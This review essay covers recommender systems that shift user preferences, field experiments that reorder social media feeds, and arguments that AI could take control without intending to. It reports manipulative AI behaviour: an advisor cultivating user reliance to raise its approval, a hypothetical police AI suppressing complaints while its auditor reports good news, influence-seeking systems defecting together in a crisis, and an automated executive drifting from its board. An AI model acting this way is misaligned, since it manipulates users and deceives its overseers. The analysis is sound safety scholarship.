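In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) propose that companies estimate a new system's influence on users before releasing it. The company first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences and uses them to predict the next choice. The company can then simulate the same users under the new system, adding each simulated choice to that user's history before predicting the next one.

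It also needs a standard for judging the result, because people's preferences change anyway. The team's measure adds up, over all the items chosen,

engagement with the user's new preferences − engagement with "safe" preferences.

The crudest version counts only the user's starting preferences as safe. In the example above, showing B six times would bring an expected 3.3 clicks, compared with 1.8 if the user's taste had not changed, so the measured shift is 1.5. For item A, it is zero. The team prefers a version that uses the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender.

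In the team's simulation, a long-horizon system pushed users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On the team's measure, the long-horizon system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system with a penalty for unwanted shifts.

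The method has some weaknesses. Random recommendations are not neutral, because they also changed users' interests in a simulation by Jiang and her co-authors. Carroll and his co-authors accept that the measure flags welcome changes as well as harmful ones. The model is trained on people's responses to older systems, so its predictions are least reliable for a new system that behaves very differently.

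The size of the penalty matters too. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a mathematical model in which recommendations pull on opinions and the system gains by agreeing with its users. Let e be the weight on engagement, x the weight on avoiding very strong recommendations, and p the combined weight on avoiding polarisation and avoiding departures from the opinions people would otherwise hold. If we leave out one of the paper's terms, a sufficient condition for a well-behaved problem is

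p > e²/(4x).

A company that doubles the weight on engagement may therefore need four times the penalty. With a weaker penalty, the recommendations that score best can leave opinions unstable. Mariano and Frasca proved this result for the model but did not estimate the weights for any real company.

### An advisor with fifteen rounds or sixteen

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves a similar result for an AI system that can only give advice. In each round it can give its most helpful answer, or it can "cultivate" reliance with a message that is slightly less useful but makes the person more likely to follow its advice in future. Its reward is the person's approval:

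approval = quality of the message + α × reliance.

Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, and α is how much approval reliance adds. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an advisor second-guess it less and so rate it more highly. In his main example, α is 1, cultivating lowers approval by 0.1, and each cultivating message closes 1% of the gap between current and full reliance. The discount factor is 0.95, and reliance does not fall during a session.

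If the person starts with no reliance, one cultivating message adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. A 15-round session has 14 later rounds after the first, and the discounted gain is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

This gain is less than the 0.1 lost by cultivating, so the best policy is never to cultivate. One more round raises the gain to about 0.102, which makes cultivating worthwhile. The system and its reward are the same in both cases, but an evaluator who tested it only in 15-round sessions would see no sign of the problem.

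The threshold is sharp, but the effect just beyond it is tiny. In a 16-round session, only the first message is worth using to cultivate, and it brings reliance to 1%. If the session never ends, the same formulas imply that cultivating is worthwhile for 64 rounds, until reliance reaches about 47%. With a discount factor below about 0.91, cultivating is never worthwhile, however long the session.

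Oberman's result concerns reliance, and he leaves changes in what the person wants to future work. As with item B, cultivating reliance brings an early loss and a later gain, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the time horizon. He also shows that resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to cultivate reliance, but users would then lose the benefits of an advisor that remembers them.

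### How far ahead real recommenders plan

One objection is that ordinary recommenders do not plan. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes reinforcement-learning recommenders, which can plan ahead, as largely experimental and not yet widely used in real products. Kasirzadeh and Evans, by contrast, say that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use them, and Carroll et al. cite work led by YouTube and Meta that improved results on real services. These accounts are compatible if some companies use the method for parts of their systems while most recommendations still come from short-term predictions.

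The usual reply is that a company's testing can favor long-term effects on users even if its software optimizes only for the next click. Suppose engineers try two versions of such a recommender on separate groups of users. One shows item A, and the other, because of some quirk in its training, shows item B. A wins by 2.0 clicks to 1.8 if the test lasts for four showings, but B wins by 6.9 to 5.0 if it lasts for ten. After the longer test, the company adopts the version that changed its users, and the engineers may never learn why it did better.

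Companies have also deliberately tuned recommenders for their effects on users' later behaviour. In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that led to more viewing later, and Facebook chose its 2018 ranking weights partly by how much people would post afterwards.

Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect of selection in a simple game. In each round a program can cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round's score but adds a full point to the next. A program designed to maximise only the current round's score should defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost always did. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Programs that had been cooperating had higher scores at selection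 time, so the training copied them, although none was designed to look ahead.

They found something similar in a toy news feed. With selection, the programs predicted clicks more accurately and learned faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Selection made these shifts larger, but the researchers stress that they built the shifts themselves into the simulation, where showing an article always increased interest in its topic.

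Repeated retraining is a weaker reason than product testing to expect a recommender system to pursue later rewards. The ordinary programs in the game kept updating from their own results and still defected, so retraining does not automatically lengthen a program's horizon. It sometimes did, however, as when a short-sighted Q-learning program with no selection cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. Because the program usually repeated its last action, it credited its present cooperation with points that its earlier cooperation had earned.

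A two-week product test rewards only changes that pay off within two weeks, so it would miss a slow shift in someone's politics. Engineers could also move users between versions during a test, so that no version kept the benefit of the changes it caused. Krueger and co-authors tried an equivalent remedy, rotating programs between copies of the environment, which worked well in the simple game but not in the news feed.

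### What would show it in a deployed system

None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender changed its users because doing so raised the score it was trained to maximize. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The YouTube audits examined what the software recommended and what people watched, but not whether the software had learned to raise its score by changing people's tastes.

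| Study | Type of result | Main assumption about users |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Simulation | Preferences never change |
| Jiang and colleagues | Proofs and simulation | Clicking or ignoring an item changes interest in it |
| Krueger and colleagues | Simulations | Showing an article raises interest in its topic |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Causal analysis and simulation | Recommendations can polarise people |
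| Carroll and colleagues | Simulation | Preferences follow a model from earlier research |
| Mariano and Frasca | Proofs | Recommendations pull on opinions |
| Oberman | Proofs and a worked example | Reliance raises approval |

A convincing test would need at least three groups of real users, assigned at random. One group would use a system that maximises the next click, and another would use the same system trained to maximise total clicks over several months. The third would see items in random order. At the end, everyone would choose from the same list, which none of the systems had ranked. If the second group's choices differed most from the random-order group's, training for long-term clicks would have caused a larger shift in preferences than training for the next click. Researchers would also have to follow people who stopped using the service, since otherwise they could mistake a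 change in who was still using it for a change in users' preferences.

To show that the system shifted users' tastes because doing so increased clicks, researchers would need to find the long-horizon system giving up clicks early and recovering them later from the users whose tastes changed. It should give up clicks by showing some items that it predicts will do worse than others, as with the first two showings of B. A system that is only experimenting also shows unpromising items, but it should stop once it has learned how people respond to them.

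Researchers should also check how much effort a user must make before the system recognises a change in preference. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) propose this measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* and call it "barrier-to-exit". The experiment with YouTube bots that switched from far-right to moderate videos measured something similar. A high barrier could keep someone's viewing narrow long after their tastes had changed, and researchers relying on clicks might mistake this for a lasting preference shift.

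Only the company that runs a service could easily carry out the full test, because outsiders cannot retrain its software with a different horizon. The test would also expose people for months to a system the researchers suspect of manipulating them. Simulating the users first, as Carroll and his co-authors propose, would reduce that risk, but researchers would still need to check the simulation against real people.

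## Experiments that change the ranking of a live feed

Simulated users behave as their designers assume, so only experiments on real people can show how a ranking affects someone's politics. Since 2020, several teams have changed the order of posts in people's own feeds and then surveyed those people.

These experiments most often measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Researchers ask people to rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. For other outcomes, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the SD is 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points.

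### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. Some users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and the others kept the usual ranking.

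People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The chronological feed had no significant effect on affective polarisation, disagreement over issues or political knowledge.

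What people see may still affect their attitudes despite this result, because a chronological feed isn't neutral. The drop in incivility and the rise in untrustworthy posts could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

The comparison group was also a problem, because Facebook temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and his co-authors did not account for this. Five social scientists pointed this out in a September 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, which Jackson (2024) describes in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*. The letter shows that the emergency changes reduced the misinformation that reached people with the ranked feed.

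The objection mainly affects the finding about untrustworthy posts. The experiment assigned users to feeds at random, so it still fairly compares a chronological feed with the one Facebook was running in those months. But Facebook's ordinary ranking may spread more misinformation than the emergency version did, and the experiment can't show what switching off the ordinary ranking would do.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

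Many of the people in the 2020 experiment had probably used a ranked feed for years. If it had already changed their views, removing it for three months might not change them back. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

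About three-quarters of participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one that switched the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and one that switched it off for ranked-feed users.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (SD) | Effect of switching off (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
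| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The changes seem to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

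The accounts that people followed may explain the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. X's algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and his co-authors found that these people's chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

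The evidence that switching the algorithm off doesn't undo its effect is good but indirect. A small sample can't explain the missing effect, because the group that lost the algorithm was three times as large as the other group, and its result was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD. But no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, and people who go out of their way to choose a chronological feed may react differently to a ranked one. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, though they accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could matter. A stricter test would switch the algorithm on for a group of new users, then off for a random half of them.

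The asymmetry does not fully explain the 2020 result, because switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarisation either. There was therefore no effect on that measure for a chronological feed to undo.

Results may also depend on timing. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to a chronological feed and finds that the switch lowers engagement on average, as in the experiment, but raises it in about a third of months. A study that covers one summer might therefore get a different result in another summer.

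### What people click on and what they say they want

X's ranked feed kept people on the site longer, which could mean that they preferred it. Economists call the preferences people show by their behaviour "revealed" and those they report when asked "stated". A feed that maximises engagement relies on revealed preferences, which can differ from stated ones. For example, someone may reply to an infuriating post and still wish they had never seen it.

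*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with the newest tweets from followed accounts for 806 users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

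| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site. So, at least for political tweets, engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted.

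The team also worked out what a feed ranked by stated preference would show. From each person's 20 or so tweets, they picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might be more pleasant without making anyone more tolerant, although the team had few tweets to choose from, and about half came from the engagement ranking.

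Each answer described a reaction to a single tweet, so the audit cannot show whether the feeling lasted. Another audit of the same site, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), measured news content instead. It restricted users to one feed or the other for three weeks and found that the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, but that this news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. The ranked feed could still cause more anger overall, because much of the political material on the site comes from people other than journalists.

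A feedback loop could cause the gap between what users engage with and what they say they want. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* found that X's ranking amplified posts that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. The paper suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the software learns from the replies to show them more of these posts. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it with an experiment.

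### Moving hostile posts up or down

Replacing a whole ranking changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of post. They recruited Americans who used X during the 2024 election campaign and had them install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded, which required no help from X. A version of the study appeared in *Science* in 2025.

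A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, distrust and support for political violence, and labelled the post if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw. After three days without changes, the extension altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved these posts far down the feed for a random group. In the other, with 529 people, it added more of them. The control groups kept their normal feeds.

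| Change to the feed | Labelled posts seen | Warmth towards the other party afterwards | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 91% fewer | 2.1 degrees warmer | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Hostile posts added | 23% more | 2.5 degrees cooler | 0.2 to 4.8 |

The two results support each other, since opposite changes had opposite effects. Most participants also said they noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But both intervals nearly reach zero. If the effect rose in proportion to exposure, removing 91% of the posts should have had about four times the effect of adding 23%. The estimates are about equal, though they are too imprecise to rule out a difference of that size.

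Participants' anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, as measured by questions inside the feed. These changes were gone in the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. The warmth effect was still present in that survey, but Piccardi and colleagues did not check whether it lasted for weeks.

Hiding hostile posts had no detectable effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted. This suggests that X could show fewer of them with little loss of engagement. It also complicates the theory that engagement ranking favours them. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Milli and her co-authors found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile tweets, but they relied on readers' judgements, defined hostility differently and used data from over a year earlier.

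### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension for a much larger and longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. It included 9,386 Americans and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, and everyone else got one of five alternatives. Researchers had submitted three of these to a competition, and the organisers chose the other two.

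| Ranking | What it did | Fall in affective polarisation (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | 0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
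| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | 0.044 |

The researchers had planned in advance to combine the five groups. Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, and the gap between the two thermometer ratings shrank by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term growth of the American gap, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. The comparison is accurate, but it makes a small effect sound large, since a gap of 50 degrees would fall only to 48.5. Part of the fall came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

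The effect on polarisation was significant at p < 0.05, but polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect, ten independent tests at that threshold would still produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction and the earlier experiment on X produced a similar result.

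The alternative rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy between groups or support for political violence. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. A feed that reduces hostility can therefore be less enjoyable.

The effects on time use were small and mixed. Active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's existing ranking did not maximize time on the site, so companies may not always have to give up usage to make a feed calmer. However, these figures cover only desktop browsers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

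### Rankings that respond to other readers

These experiments had too few participants to change what everyone else on the platform saw. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site where each reader's choices changed the list shown to the next reader, and reported the results in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Readers saw ten articles about the same event, by outlets ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. They clicked on one and could then say that they would like or share it.

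The site kept a ranking for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. After each click, the article gained

points = (1 + η × h) × (1 − λ × o)

in each group's ranking. Here h is 1 if the reader liked or shared the article and 0 if not, while o is 1 for the groups the reader did not belong to and 0 for the reader's own. The number η is the reward for active engagement, and λ is the degree of personalisation. When both are zero, every click counts as one point for everyone. When η is 100 and λ is 1, an article that a reader likes gains 101 points in that reader's group and none in the others.

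In a first experiment with 432 people, about half of those with strong views liked or shared what they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% of the rest. With η at 100, a click from someone with strong views is therefore worth about 51 points on average, and a click from someone else about 36 (taking 35% as typical). Articles that attract readers with strong views rise in the ranking, and other readers then find them near the top.

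The loop also depends on readers favouring whatever is at the top, which they did, but only mildly. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to get a click, so the first article had roughly twice the chance of the tenth. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found something similar by showing 585 people screenshots of a Reddit feed with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%, which would turn a 30% chance into about 20%. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choice, and a post's position did not change how trustworthy they thought it was.

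D'Ignazi and his co-authors then ran the full loop with 1,534 people, comparing the neutral setting with the one that combined both features. With both features on, left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and less on centrist ones. In the ranking for right-leaning readers, strongly right-wing articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

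The settings were deliberately extreme. A like counted 100 times as much as a click alone, whereas the largest of Facebook's 2018 weights was 30 times the smallest. The experiment also changed personalisation and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations could separate their effects. In the simulations, personalisation did more than the engagement reward to divide what left-leaning and right-leaning readers clicked on. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks but not whether readers' opinions changed.

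Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg's *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) suggests that similar problems can arise without an engagement-maximising algorithm. They simulated a simple social network whose users were language models with political identities. The models, which could post, repost and follow one another, sorted themselves into partisan groups. A few accounts received most of the attention, and polarised users' posts spread furthest. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and a ranking designed to bridge divides. These brought modest improvements at best, and some made the problems worse.

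The suspected loop is between reposting and following. A repost introduces an account to new people, some of whom follow it and repost its later messages. Removing the ranking software would leave this loop in place. The simulated users are language models, which may imitate the loudest partisans in their training data rather than typical users, so the simulation is weaker evidence about people than an experiment on real users.

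### Effects on everyone at once

The experiments on live feeds changed what a few thousand people saw, while their friends, journalists and politicians kept writing for the old ranking. Because the treated and control groups read posts from the same writers, comparing the two groups cannot show whether a ranking leads political parties to attack each other more. Polish and Spanish parties told Facebook that its ranking had this effect.

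Feedback across a platform can make a new ranking's total effect larger or smaller than its direct effect. Suppose a better ranking directly narrows each user's thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Calmer users then share calmer posts, and each degree of improvement leads to a further g degrees across the platform. If everyone gets the new ranking, the total improvement is 1.5/(1 − g), which is 3 degrees when g is 0.5 and 7.5 degrees when g is 0.8. If provocative writers respond by trying harder, g could be negative, and at −0.5 the total is only 1 degree. An experiment on scattered individuals would measure an effect of about 1.5 degrees in every case.

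Stray and colleagues expect the effect on a whole platform to be larger than the one they measured, because less polarised people share less polarising posts and because writers would adapt. Both reasons are plausible, but their experiment could not test either. A further experiment could do so by changing the ranking for entire countries or regions, chosen at random, and comparing them. Only the companies could run it, and the results would be imprecise because there are so few places to compare.

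Another limit is that six months, though long for an experiment, is too short to show changes in party loyalties or the careers of political writers, which take years. The team argues that users usually adjust to a new ranking within about three months, which may be true of their habits. People also build up the list of accounts they follow over time, partly from the algorithm's suggestions. Milli and colleagues point out that earlier ranking had affected even their chronological comparison, because it had influenced whom people followed and what writers had learned to post. Comparing the two feeds could therefore understate the total effect of ranking since it began.

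### How large the effects are

The experiments on live feeds are easiest to compare by their effects on affective polarisation.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length of change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Either feed to the other | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 cooler |
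| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The four experiments tested different things, so their results do not conflict. The two that compared a company's ranking with a chronological feed found no effect on affective polarisation. The two that changed how particular kinds of post were ranked found small effects in the expected direction. Existing rankings may therefore be no more polarising than a list of the newest posts, while a ranking designed to reduce hostility could be less polarising than either.

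The evidence on political opinions is less clear. Switching on X's algorithm made users' views more conservative, but the experiment on Facebook and Instagram only switched rankings off, so it did not test the same change. X's result also depends on what its algorithm promoted in 2023. An algorithm that favoured other material might move people the other way or not at all.

None of the measured effects is large. Warmth shifted by about 2 degrees on a scale of 100, and political views on X shifted by about an eighth of a standard deviation. Stray and his co-authors cite a review of other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly one-off exercises, that had an average effect of 5.4 degrees. How long those effects last is uncertain. A change to a feed can reach every user daily for as long as the company keeps it, so even a small effect could matter if it persists. But the experiments do not support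 the claim that ranking is the main cause of political hostility in the United States. For that to be true, ranking would need to have large effects on writers or on the whole network, which nobody has yet measured.

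## The argument that AI could take control without intending to

The experiments on live feeds measured how one kind of software affects people who still make most of their own decisions. Some writers on AI safety worry more about a future in which software makes most of the decisions in companies and governments. Three of their arguments describe how people could lose the ability to steer society without any system trying to take it from them. Paul Christiano's argument (2019) is about measurement, Andrew Critch's (2021) is about competition, and the one by Jan Kulveit and his co-authors (2025) is about society's need for human work.

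Christiano, Critch and Kulveit disagree about how much intent alignment would help. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or firm it works for wants. Christiano's scenario assumes that researchers fail to achieve this, while Critch and Kulveit think people could lose control even if researchers largely succeed.

### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano compares two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote cannot learn in this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier to measure than preventing crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. His argument runs roughly as follows:

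1. Trial and error works much better for goals that people can measure easily and soon than for other goals.
2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it can test far more strategies than people can.
3. Companies and governments will therefore give AI proxy objectives, such as profit or a low number of complaints.
4. Under strong optimisation, the proxies come apart from what people wanted.
5. People repair the proxies for a while, but the job eventually becomes too complex for them, and they hand it to systems that also learn from measurable results.

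He concludes that human intentions gradually stop determining where society goes.

The first four steps are Goodhart's law with more computing power, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth. Neth's "chill optimization" works only if people notice when things get worse. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints, and the AI does so partly by making complaints harder to file. The city then buys a second system to audit the first and trains it on how satisfied councillors are with its reports. If councillors prefer good news, the second system will learn to report it. This example is invented, but Christiano expects automated law enforcement to create a false sense of security in much this way. By contrast, Facebook's managers had researchers who told them what the ranking formula was doing.

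Christiano takes his examples from business and politics rather than from social media feeds. In one, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they have had an effect. Readers of the essay later suggested feeds as an early case, citing Russell's claim that recommender systems make users more predictable.

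The second part of the essay does involve systems with aims of their own. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that wanted influence would score well for as long as good behaviour brought it influence. Many such systems might then stop cooperating at the same time during a war or some other crisis. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce them. They would be acting deliberately, so they belong to a different argument, although he thinks the slow loss of control in the first part could turn into this faster one.

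### Historical precedents

In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which finds the best combination of quantities within fixed limits. He later used a computer to plan his diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

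A critic on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, uses the story to argue against Christiano. The critic argues that people try a new method on everything, then stop using it where they notice it fails. The critic also saw no sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use.

The diet is a less reassuring precedent than it seems. Dantzig could see immediately that the answer was absurd, and it had no effect until he chose to act on it. A pricing program or a feed acts before anyone checks its output, and its faults can be subtle. Another participant defended Christiano by saying the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. That explains the missing evidence, but it also means almost nothing seen so far could count against the scenario.

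People might also notice a bad proxy and keep using it. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons. Each company or agency does better in the short term by using the system, and influential people who profit from it oppose regulation. People may be unable to tell for a long time whether things are getting worse, because they really are getting richer. Society may come to depend on the systems, and the systems may eventually resist being changed.

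Clarke's precedents include the adoption of farming, which arguably made most people's lives worse but lasted because it was productive and people lost the skills of hunting and gathering. Another is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first, but manipulation, confiscation and war later took away much of their control over their future. The British had aims of their own, so this precedent is a better model of growing dependence than of the final loss of control. Farming is closer to an outcome nobody chose, although farmers continued to govern themselves.

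Even present-day examples are open to dispute. Clarke cites software that American police departments keep using, despite its bias against people of colour, because it is cheap and helps them meet crime targets. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that it is not obvious whether people would, on reflection, prefer a biased algorithm with less crime or biased officers with more. Without knowing which they would prefer, it is impossible to show that the proxy has failed.

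### Competition that continues whoever takes part

Critch's essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that tends towards the same outcome whoever carries out each step.

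His main example is a story about a "production web". Software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that use it negotiate and decide faster than their competitors. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with one another, until they need nothing from anyone outside the network. Their human workers leave with generous payments. Goods become so cheap and plentiful that it is hard to prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on those companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need but machines don't.

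Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business. The ending is the same because the argument does not depend on who goes first:

1. Companies that automate their decisions produce more, and faster, than companies that wait for people.
2. Companies that hold back lose business, so automation continues whichever of them starts it.
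3. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones, so governments are under pressure to allow it.
4. Automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, while people come to depend on them.

People could therefore lose control of the economy, and in the end die out, without any one company or system being the main cause.

Competition works here as a damping loop. If one company automates more slowly, its customers move to faster rivals, and the total amount of automation hardly changes. This is why Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down a single system would be enough. He would also reduce the pressure to compete and design better ways for companies and countries to cooperate. He does not think all such processes are harmful, and he supports a proposal for regulators to compete at controlling the risks of AI.

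Most of Critch's stories work through markets. In the fastest, a "flash economy", trading organisations run by software make deals with almost every major company within 150 days. He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries' warning systems respond to a false alarm with an all-out attack. In one variant people have to launch the attack, but they have orders to do so whenever the system reports an incoming one, so the outcome is the same. Critch connects these stories with Perrow's account of tightly coupled systems, and adds that people often patch such systems by coupling them even more tightly.

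### Whether aligned companies would still serve their owners

Christiano objected to the production web in an exchange with Critch. He agreed that an intent-aligned company would automate everything and invest heavily, but argued that it would do so on behalf of its shareholders, and that the story does not explain why it would stop giving them the proceeds. He also argued that an aligned chief executive could tell the board what was going wrong. If drinking water ran short, he thought, an aligned company would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity for its machines.

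Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the automated chief executive consults the board regularly at first. The board finds that these meetings slow the company down and asks for fewer, even though the system warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board would like the companies to slow down together, but none can risk doing it alone, and antitrust law may hinder an agreement. To Christiano, a system that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard case of misalignment.

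Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word. The rest is about how much growth a company gives up by continuing to serve people. Christiano gives the example of an investor who saves 95% of income in a world where the average is 99%. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. By the time the economy has grown by a factor of G, the investor's share of it has been multiplied by

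G^(0.95/0.99 − 1).

If G is 10,000, the result is 0.69, a loss of about a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a loss of half. The same formula applies to larger handicaps.

| Growth rate compared with the average | Share kept after the economy grows 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 96% (Christiano's example) | 69% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano is right that competition would take an extremely long time to push people aside if looking after them reduces growth by a few per cent, but Critch's story becomes much more plausible if it halves growth. Critch accepts that supporting people would be a very small disadvantage in the long run, but expects a larger one early on, when companies that wait for human decisions compete with companies that do not. Neither had data on the size of this disadvantage.

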